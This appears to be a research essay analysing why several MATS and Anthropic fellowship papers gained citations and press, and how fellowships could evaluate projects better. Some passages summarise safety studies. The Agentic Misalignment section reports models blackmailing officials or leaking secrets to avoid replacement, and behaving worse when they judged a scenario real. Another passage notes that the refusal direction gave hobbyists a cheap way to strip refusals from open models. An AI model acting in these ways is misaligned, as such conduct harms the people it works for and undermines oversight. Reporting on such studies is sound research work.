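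The original research circle contributed more to follow-up work on out-of-context reasoning. Evans's later collaborators extended it in *Connecting the Dots* and then found emergent misalignment, which drew far more attention to what models infer from their training data. Persona vectors also led to a major follow-up under the same mentor, in which Lu and colleagues studied the assistant axis. However, independent teams produced most of the evidence on when preventative steering fails.

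It's too early to say for subliminal learning. Outside teams have done much of the research on its causes and limits, but the first paper was well known before most of those studies appeared.

Low costs probably mattered more for this follow-on work than for the original discoveries. Fellows could have used their program's budget to pay for a more expensive experiment, but a student trying to reproduce it often couldn't have afforded to. Most of the studies that tested subliminal learning used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which cost at most a few tens of dollars per run. The refusal method also saved hobbyists work, because removing the direction required only requests, whereas fine-tuning a model to stop refusing would have required collecting harmful requests with suitable answers.

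## Does the backing of a frontier laboratory explain the reach?

Persona vectors and subliminal learning both came out of the program at Anthropic, a frontier laboratory (one of the few companies that train the most capable AI models). Anthropic announced them to a large audience, which may partly explain why they are famous but can't make them correct.

### What Anthropic supplied

A laboratory can help a project by providing research ideas from its own work, its employees' time, access to models that outsiders can't use, and publicity.

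| Result | Internal ideas | Staff time | Internal models | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona vectors | Possibly | Jack Lindsey | None (Qwen and Llama) | Main website |
| Subliminal learning | Possibly | Samuel Marks | None (mainly OpenAI's models and Qwen) | Alignment Science Blog |
| Circuit tracer | Yes, the method itself | Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey | None (open models) | Main website |

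"Possibly" means the idea may have come from a mentor on Anthropic's staff. None of the three results needed a model that only Anthropic could run. Persona vectors relied on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write prompts, but any paying customer could have done the same.

The subliminal learning paper, by Cloud and colleagues, has weaker ties to Anthropic than its reputation suggests. Only one of its eight authors, Marks, was an Anthropic employee. Two were fellows, three worked at Owain Evans's nonprofit, Truthful AI, and the other two were at the Warsaw University of Technology and the Alignment Research Center. Even so, the software developer Simon Willison called it a paper "from Anthropic" when he linked to it on his blog on 22 July 2025. Persona vectors was also a joint effort. *Toward Steering LLM Personality* lists UT Austin, UC Berkeley, Constellation and Truthful AI alongside Anthropic.

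The two papers also got different publicity. Anthropic announced persona vectors on its main website, in a post that opens with Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatening users and xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Subliminal learning appeared on a more technical company blog, and Cloud and colleagues cross-posted it to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. Subliminal learning still seems to have had at least as much press coverage, which suggests that being announced on the main website was not decisive.

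### The same people with and without Anthropic's program

Comparing papers by the same person is one way to isolate a laboratory's effect. Andy Arditi worked on the refusal direction in MATS and on persona vectors at Anthropic. Evans was the senior author of the reversal curse paper, which came out of MATS, and a senior author of the subliminal learning paper, which came out of Anthropic's program.

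MATS publishes citation counts only for the two MATS papers, but we can still calculate how many citations each Anthropic paper would have needed by the date of MATS's count to match the monthly average of the MATS paper it is paired with.

| Paper | Preprint | Date of count | Citations | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction | June 2024 | 10 March 2026 | 502 | 24 |
| Persona vectors | July 2025 | 10 March 2026 | about 180 needed to match | 24 |
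| Reversal curse | September 2023 | 17 August 2026 | 461 | 13 |
| Subliminal learning | July 2025 | 17 August 2026 | about 170 needed to match | 13 |

The figure of 502 comes from MATS's page for summer 2024, which lists the refusal paper even though the work began in the previous cohort. Arditi and colleagues first submitted the paper on 17 June 2024, almost 21 months before the count.

Even with all four counts, these comparisons would be hard to interpret. A new paper gets few citations in its first months, because other researchers need time to read it and write their own papers, so a monthly average understates the pace of the two newer papers. Growth of the field has the opposite effect. If the number of papers that might cite a result grows by a factor of *g* each year, a paper published *T* years later has

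*g*ᵀ

times as many potential citations at the same age. Subliminal learning came out about 1.8 years after the reversal curse. If the field grew by 50% a year, which is only an assumption for illustration, subliminal learning would need about twice as many citations at the same age to be equally popular.

The topics differ as well. The refusal direction gave people a cheap way to modify open models, while persona vectors mainly help developers prevent problems. In both pairs the Anthropic paper came second, when Arditi and Evans were already better known. Evans also co-authored the persona vectors paper, so the pairs overlap.

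The refusal paper also had laboratory ties. It lists Anthropic as Nina Panickssery's affiliation, and Neel Nanda worked at Google DeepMind. Neither company ran the project or made it a flagship announcement, so the comparison is between a paper with a little laboratory involvement and one with a lot.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, another paper by Arditi, is a closer match for persona vectors. It came out in September 2025, less than two months after persona vectors, and the team again included Oscar Obeso and Nanda. By 10 March 2026 it had 10 citations according to MATS, fewer than two a month. The persona vectors paper almost certainly had many more, judging by how many teams have tested or extended its work. Anthropic's publicity may explain some of the gap, but so may the subject, because a general method for any character trait has more uses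 than a detector for made-up names and dates.

### How much can publicity add?

*Tweets to Citations* (Weissburg et al., 2024) compared machine learning papers shared by two popular Twitter accounts with papers matched by subject, year and place of publication. The shared papers had a median citation count two to three times as high. If a laboratory's announcement had the same effect, it could explain much of a paper's success.

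However, the people who ran the accounts chose what to share. They may have recognised papers that would have done well anyway, and matching can't fully correct for that.

A randomised experiment avoids this problem. In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (2024), Branch and colleagues, life scientists with large Twitter followings, repeatedly picked five articles from the same journal and month and tweeted about one chosen at random. The tweeted articles immediately got several times as many downloads as the others. Three years later they had 7% to 12% more citations, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

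This is better evidence about cause and effect, but it comes from a different field. AI researchers face thousands of new preprints a month and may depend more on social media to choose what to read. Neither study covered official company accounts. The effect on AI papers could be anywhere from negligible to a doubling or more.

### MATS papers with and without laboratory co-authors

Several well-known MATS papers came out within about five months of each other, so the field's growth hardly affects a comparison between them. The counts below are from MATS's pages for winter 2022-23 and summer 2023. MATS dates them all 17 August 2026, except the count for sparse autoencoders, which it dates 9 August.

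| Paper | First version | Frontier laboratory staff among the authors | Citations | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders (Cunningham) | September 2023 | None | 1,062 | 31 |
| *Representation Engineering* | October 2023 | None | 924 | 27 |
| Sycophancy | October 2023 | Many, from Anthropic | 757 | 22 |
| Contrastive activation addition | December 2023 | Evan Hubinger (Anthropic), the mentor | 671 | 21 |
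| Reversal curse | September 2023 | None | 461 | 13 |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* | February 2024 | Several, from Anthropic | 244 | 8 |

The two most cited papers had no authors from a frontier laboratory. The least cited had several, and it won a best paper award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. These are all successful papers, so they can't show whether a laboratory's backing helps an average project get noticed. But if laboratory co-authors reliably doubled or tripled citations, papers with such co-authors would probably rank higher in the table.

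Papers by Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher who mentors many fellows, are a less selective sample. He co-authored at least six of the papers on MATS's summer 2024 page. On 10 March 2026, these had between 8 and 91 citations each, while the refusal paper had 502. Some of the six were much newer than the refusal paper, but the most cited, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, came out only about three months after it. Having an Anthropic co-author is therefore not enough to make a paper famous.

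The same is true of a well-known senior author. Evans co-authored four of the MATS papers released in the last four months of 2023. By August 2026, their citation counts ranged from 461 for the reversal curse paper to 11 for *Tell, don't show*. His audience was much the same for all four, so most of the difference must come from the papers themselves or from luck.

### The sycophancy paper

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* is the most cited paper on MATS's winter 2022-23 page and the best example of a project that used a laboratory's resources. The team, which included the fellow Meg Tong, tested five AI assistants and found that all were consistently sycophantic across four kinds of writing task.

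The researchers then looked for the cause in how developers train assistants. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a preference model to predict which answer a person would prefer. The assistant then learns to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. According to the abstract on MATS's page, people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Selecting answers with a preference model could also make them less truthful.

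One of the preference models was the one Anthropic used to train Claude 2. Outsiders couldn't have run the experiment on that model, although they could have tested the assistants and studied public preference data. Anthropic's involvement therefore improved the research as well as the publicity, because the experiment linked the behaviour to the training of a commercial model.

Sycophancy became a more important topic in April 2025. VentureBeat recounts that an update that month made OpenAI's GPT-4o so sycophantic that it endorsed harmful behaviour. The paper was an obvious one to cite for anyone who wrote about sycophancy afterwards, so some of its 757 citations are probably due to this incident, which had nothing to do with Anthropic's publicity in 2023.

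### Agentic misalignment

Press coverage and citations don't always go together. *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025, drew wide press coverage. MATS counts the paper's first three authors, Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and Caleb Larson, as fellows.

The researchers placed 16 leading models from several developers in simulated companies. Each model had a harmless business goal, could read sensitive information, and could send emails without approval. They then either told the model that the company would replace it with a newer version or gave the company a new direction that conflicted with the model's goal. According to the abstract on MATS's page, models from every developer sometimes resorted to harmful acts such as blackmailing officials or leaking secrets to competitors. The models often did so even when directly ordered not to.

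The main criticism is that the scenarios were contrived. The researchers reported harmful behaviour in cases where it was the only way for a model to avoid replacement or reach its goal, whereas a real employee or AI agent usually has other options. The models may also have noticed that the situation was artificial. When the researchers told Claude to judge whether it was in a test, it misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said it was being tested. This makes it hard to tell how often a model would do the same in ordinary use. The researchers said they had seen no such behaviour in real deployments and presented the study as a stress test.

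By 10 March 2026, the study had 61 citations, or about seven a month since June. The formal preprint came out only in October, so the count probably misses some citations of the original web version. Even double that rate would be well below the refusal paper's monthly average, though that paper had had a year longer to become known. Newspapers can easily report a story about blackmail, but unlike the refusal direction, it doesn't give researchers a simple method to build on.

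The study also required little that only Anthropic had. The team released its methods, and most leading models are available through public APIs. Anthropic's name may have mattered more to journalists, because a company reporting that its own product would blackmail people is more newsworthy than an outside critic making the same claim.

### Subliminal learning before and after *Nature*

Subliminal learning had two public launches about nine months apart, so Anthropic's publicity can be compared with a journal's. Researchers and technical writers noticed the preprint quickly in July 2025. *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, credited Anthropic and Truthful AI and called the work the most interesting recent research on language models that the blogger had seen. The paper had therefore already reached readers outside AI safety.

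*Nature* published the peer-reviewed version on 15 April 2026. The journal promoted it with a commentary and a press release, which Nature Asia carried. The release attributes the work to "Alex Cloud and colleagues" and doesn't mention Anthropic. Live Science then covered the paper under the headline *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, taken from a misaligned student model's answer to a user who was tired of her husband.

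Live Science mentions that Cloud worked at Anthropic, but the company seems to have had little part in the article. Cloud and Evans had not replied to requests for comment before publication. The article instead quotes Oskar Hollinsworth, one of the paper's reviewers for *Nature*, who compared the effect to students taking a class in underwater basket weaving and coming out with their professor's addictions to alcohol and gambling. Hollinsworth works at the nonprofit FAR.AI and appears to be a former MATS fellow himself, since MATS lists someone of that name in its summer 2023 cohort.

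Publication in *Nature* brought new coverage without much help from Anthropic, and it is also a sign of quality for editors who are wary of preprints. The effect of the first launch is harder to attribute, because Anthropic's blog, the Alignment Forum and the authors' followers all spread the news at once. Scientific American described Cloud as an "Anthropic research fellow" in its coverage, which links the work to the company even though most of the team worked elsewhere.

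Emergent misalignment is the best available comparison. Evans and two other members of the subliminal learning team, Jan Betley and Anna Sztyber-Betley, published it in February 2025, only five months before subliminal learning. Both papers reported unexpected effects of training data and included alarming quotations, but emergent misalignment didn't come from a frontier laboratory or a laboratory's fellowship. Filan (2025), interviewing Evans for a podcast that June, said the paper had circulated on social media among people concerned about existential risk from AI. It appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, three months before subliminal learning did.

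The comparison isn't perfect, because the attention to emergent misalignment probably helped the later paper. Still, it shows that this group could reach a wide audience and a leading journal without Anthropic's backing. Anthropic gave Cloud and Minh Le time, money and supervision, and its name probably brought some early readers. But subliminal learning would probably have become well known even if another organisation had announced it.

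## What can success stories teach about designing a fellowship?

Each of the five cases had an engaged mentor, but so did projects that nobody remembers, and those mentors were equally engaged. Someone designing a new fellowship therefore can't conclude from these cases alone that close mentoring produces famous results. Drawing lessons only from successes is called survivorship bias.

Suppose a program has run 100 projects, of which 10 are now celebrated and 90 forgotten. Eight of the celebrated projects and 72 of the forgotten ones had close mentoring, which is 80% of each group. The success rate is then 10% both with close mentoring (8 of 80) and without it (2 of 20), even though most of the success stories feature a close mentor.

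To learn something from a feature, a designer needs its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = *P*(feature | celebrated) / *P*(feature | forgotten)

Multiplying the odds of success by this ratio gives the odds for a project that has the feature. Here the ratio is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, so the odds stay at 10 to 90. If only 36 of the 90 forgotten projects had close mentoring, the ratio would be 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, and the odds would rise to 20 to 90, a chance of about 18%. Counting directly gives the same chance, because 8 of the 44 closely mentored projects would be successes.

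Success stories can show how common close mentoring was among successful projects, but not how common it was among the others. Even if it were twice as common among the successful ones, that wouldn't prove that mentoring helped, since mentors may give more time to projects that already look promising.

Having only five cases makes this worse. If 80% of all projects have some feature, five projects picked at random will all have it 33% of the time (0.8⁵). These five cases share people and methods, so the chance that they all have the feature is higher still.

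### The missing projects

MATS reported 446 fellows, more than 150 papers and more than 7,400 citations when it advertised its summer 2026 program. Five of those papers, about 3%, belong to the five cases. The share of projects is smaller because some never became papers. MATS doesn't seem to publish how many fellows have started the program.

MATS's citation count has grown quickly, from about 5,200 for 115 papers when it advertised its ninth program to more than 17,000 for 215 papers by August 2026. The average rose from about 45 citations per paper to about 79. Papers continue to be cited for years, so a program's total can rise even if its newest fellows achieve very little.

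A few papers account for a large share of the total citations. MATS's cohort pages list eight papers with more than 400 citations each.

| Paper | Citations |
|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | 1,062 |
| *Representation Engineering* | 924 |
| Sycophancy | 757 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 671 |
| Refusal direction | 502 |
| Activation addition | 475 |
| Reversal curse | 461 |
| *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* | 449 |
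| Total | 5,301 |

These eight papers are less than 4% of MATS's 215 but have about 31% of its 17,000 citations. The 31% is a rough estimate because the citation count for the refusal direction paper dates from March 2026 and the others from August, and because MATS rounds its total down. That total may also leave out some of the eight papers. Other pages may list highly cited papers missing here, in which case the real top eight have a larger share.

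MATS reports an h-index of 59, meaning that 59 of its papers have at least 59 citations each and the rest have at most 59. The median paper is among the rest, so it has at most 59 citations, well below the average of 79. But having 59 papers cited that often also suggests that MATS's record doesn't depend only on a few famous results.

### Did Anthropic's fellows become less successful?

In a job posting for its May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic wrote that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (2026) gives this figure for the first cohort. In a newer announcement, the company said that over 65% of more than 200 fellows have published work from their fellowship.

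The newer employment figure is also lower, but it measures something different. The earlier posting said over 40% of fellows "received a full-time offer", while Anthropic now says over 35% joined the company. If 40% got offers and seven in eight of them accepted, 35% would join, so these figures don't show a decline.

One possible cause of the drop in publications is that recent fellows haven't finished their work. If 80% of fellows still publish eventually, but 38 of 200 are too recent to have published anything, then about 130 of the other 162 would have published, which is 65% of the total. The program has grown quickly and runs several cohorts a year, so 38 is a modest assumption.

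The table shows how strong this effect can be, using publication tracker data from MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* (2026). Round 6 took place in summer 2024, and the rounds ending in .1 appear to be extensions. The table counts each fellow only in their latest round.

| Round | Fellows | Share with a publication | Mean citations per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
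| 6.0 | 42 | 62% | 33.0 |
| 6.1 | 33 | 94% | 37.8 |
| 7.0 | 27 | 70% | 10.3 |
| 7.1 | 46 | 80% | 18.9 |
| 8.0 | 21 | 48% | 0.9 |
| 8.1 | 75 | 63% | 8.3 |
| 9.0 | 87 | 14% | 2.2 |

Fellows in round 9 had had only about six months to publish, compared with about two years for round 6, so the 14% figure doesn't show that the program had collapsed. The gap between 62% and 94% in round 6 doesn't measure the effect of the extension alone, because MATS chose who could continue partly by asking their mentors.

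A second possible cause is regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. If Anthropic's first cohort had 12 fellows and the program's underlying publication rate was 65%, at least 10 of the 12 would publish about 15% of the time. A company is more likely to expand a program after a good start, so large programs will often have had lucky pilots. Persona vectors and subliminal learning both came from this first cohort, and regression to the mean is a reason not to expect two such famous results from every cohort.

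Growth could also have lowered average quality, if later mentors were less experienced or later fellows less able. There's little evidence of this at MATS. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* (2026) reports that mentors' average ratings of their fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from round 6 to round 9. But mentors may grade fellows against their current peers, which would hide a slow decline.

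Unfinished work could explain the whole drop at Anthropic. Comparing the cohorts' publication rates at the same point, such as one year after each ended, would settle the question.

### When one project outweighs the rest

Citations are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few papers receive much of the total. Small samples of papers are therefore misleading even when they aren't biased.

In another invented program, one of 100 projects has 1,000 citations and the other 99 have 10 each, so the average is 19.9. A random sample of 10 projects has a 90% chance of missing the big success and averaging 10, and a 10% chance of including it and averaging 109. No sample of 10 gives an average close to 19.9. If two identical programs ran 10 projects each and only one had the big success, that program's average would be nearly 11 times the other's.

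A sample of famous successes is a worse guide to designing a fellowship than a sample of all projects, because it includes only unusually successful ones. Those projects may have had more luck than most as well as better ideas, and a new program can't copy the luck.

MATS has long planned around the view that a small number of very promising fellows probably account for most of its expected impact. In their review of the summer 2023 program, Rocket, Gil and colleagues used this view to justify a demanding application process, which accepted 69 of 461 applicants. That justification only works if the program can recognise those fellows in advance, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

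MATS (2026), an unsigned overview of the program's selection data, found that scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relationship to mentors' later ratings of the fellows. In MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, all the available application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three rounds. Each round had fewer than 70 fellows, so even these figures may be too high.

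Other programs have had similar results. Brass and Akabas (2025) report that application metrics for American MD-PhD programs didn't predict students' performance or later research careers. *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores Were Not Predictive* reports the same for a university group's interviews. These comparisons cover only people who were admitted, and prediction is harder without the weakest applicants. Selection may therefore be good at screening out unsuitable people but poor at identifying who will produce work as influential as Arditi's.

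### What alumni surveys can show

Even a survey sent to everyone can have survivorship bias, because not everyone answers. Only 46% of alumni replied to the 2024 survey by MATS, and 68% of those who did had published alignment research. Based on the survey alone, the share of all alumni who had published could be anywhere from 31%, if none of the others had, to 85%, if all of them had.

The analysis of a 2025 survey by MATS treats the results as an upper bound because successful alumni were more likely to respond. As a rough check, all ten respondents from round 5 reported a publication, while the publication tracker found one for only 33 of that round's 51 fellows. For rounds 6 and 7, the two sources give similar rates, 74% and 76%. But the tracker had several more months to find new papers, so the respondents had probably published more than the average fellow at the time of the survey.

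Asking alumni what would have happened without the program is less reliable, because they can only guess. Half of the summer 2023 MATS fellows said they might have done independent research instead. Thirteen would probably have had a mentor elsewhere, and one expected to do the same internship with the same mentor remotely. Yet all 17 who answered an optional question said they would have used their time less well without MATS. Both answers can be true, but they make it hard to tell how many of the papers exist because of the program.

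Success stories usually give the mentor a large role and rarely mention the other fellows in the office. The 2024 survey corrects this bias by drawing on what alumni experienced directly. In it, 82% said their peers provided a significant part of the program's value or most of it, compared with 72% for mentors. Some alumni also pointed out drawbacks, such as the required research plan and talk, which took time away from research.

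Even simple survey answers are easy to misread. In the 2025 survey, alumni most often said MATS had helped by improving their research or technical skills (32 respondents), followed by strengthening their résumés (30) and providing professional connections (24). In its own summary, MATS says that connections and résumés dominate the list, but they outnumber skills only when added together.

### The case for case studies

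The five cases are still useful, because a single success is enough to show that something is possible. Before 2023, a sceptic could reasonably have doubted that newcomers with a few months and a small budget could produce results that leading laboratories would build on. The discovery of the refusal direction shows that they can, however many other projects failed.

One success can show that a condition isn't necessary. The research for "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" needed neither a large compute budget nor access to a company's private models, so a fellowship without either can still hope to produce a major result. Survivorship bias doesn't affect this conclusion, because it doesn't depend on how often such projects succeed.

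Case studies also show how events led to one another, which averages hide. Arditi's team found the refusal direction after a search for a circuit had stalled. A program that judged fellows by how closely they kept to their original plan might have discouraged that change of plan. This suggests the hypothesis that programs do better when they let fellows change plans midway, which can then be tested on projects that aren't famous.

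Skipping that test is risky because a stalled project and a sudden change of plan make a good story, even though many failed projects probably had both.

### Better ways to find out

The cheapest improvement is for mentors to record their predictions in advance, as the probability that each project will meet some fixed standard within two years. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average of

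(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and lower scores are better. If 10 of 100 projects succeed, someone who gives every project a 10% chance scores 0.09 without knowing anything about individual projects. Suppose a mentor gives 40% to 15 projects, of which 6 succeed, and 5% to the other 85, of which 4 succeed. That mentor scores about 0.074, which is evidence of real foresight.

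MATS already collects something similar to forecasts of fellows' success. In summer 2023, a staff member and seven alumni graded every fellow's research plan halfway through. But MATS used the grades to help decide who got an extension, so a good grade could partly cause the success it predicted. Forecasts made for research should stay hidden from anyone making such decisions.

Comparing applicants on either side of the cut-off would take several rounds in Nanda's small stream, but it could be quicker across MATS as a whole. For summer 2026, MATS received about 2,200 applications, sent roughly 600 on to individual streams, made about 120 offers and put about 63 people on a waiting list. Comparing people on the waiting list with the last ones to receive offers in the same stream would be more informative than comparing applicants on either side of the cut at 600. That earlier cut is convenient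 in being based mainly on a numerical score, but applicants just above it almost never got a place either, and MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that some applicants passed it without reaching the required score.

Rejected applicants often try again. According to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26% of applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. Researchers can allow for this by dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in participation:

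effect = (difference in outcomes) / (difference in the share who took part)

For example, suppose 50% of those just above the line publish within two years, compared with 40% of those just below it. If 90% of the first group and 30% of the second eventually took part, the estimated effect of taking part is 10 / 0.6, or about 17 percentage points. This assumes that the offer doesn't affect people who don't take part. The estimate also requires publication data on unsuccessful applicants, but MATS's tracker covers only alumni.

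Random assignment would give the clearest answers. Mentors could mark several applicants as acceptable and let a lottery choose among them. This would weaken selection less than it seems, because MATS concluded from its own analysis that ranking people within the top fifth of applicants is largely guesswork. A program could also randomise how fellows get their projects. In summer 2023, about a quarter of fellows had full control over their research direction, another quarter received a project or picked one from a list, and the rest were in between. Assigning fellows to these groups at random would directly test whether mentors choose better questions than fellows do.

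The main obstacle is the number of projects needed. A rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference *d* between two groups is

projects per group ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the average success rate. To detect a doubling in the rate of famous results from 1 in 30 to 1 in 15, a program would need about 684 projects in each group. With 120 fellows a round and one project each, that would take more than 11 rounds. Detecting a rise in the publication rate from 60% to 75% would take about 156 projects per group, or fewer than three rounds. Experiments therefore have to use common outcomes, such as publication or scores from reviewers who don't know which group a project was in. Whether the same changes also produce more famous results would remain uncertain.

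Finally, programs could publish a list of every project that fellows start, with a few lines on what happened to each. MATS already has a written plan from each fellow, so most of the information exists. Some mentors would object to giving away ideas they still want to pursue, and some fellows wouldn't want a public record of a failed first project. Publishing the list two years later, without fellows' names, would address most of these concerns and still give researchers the forgotten projects they need to estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio.
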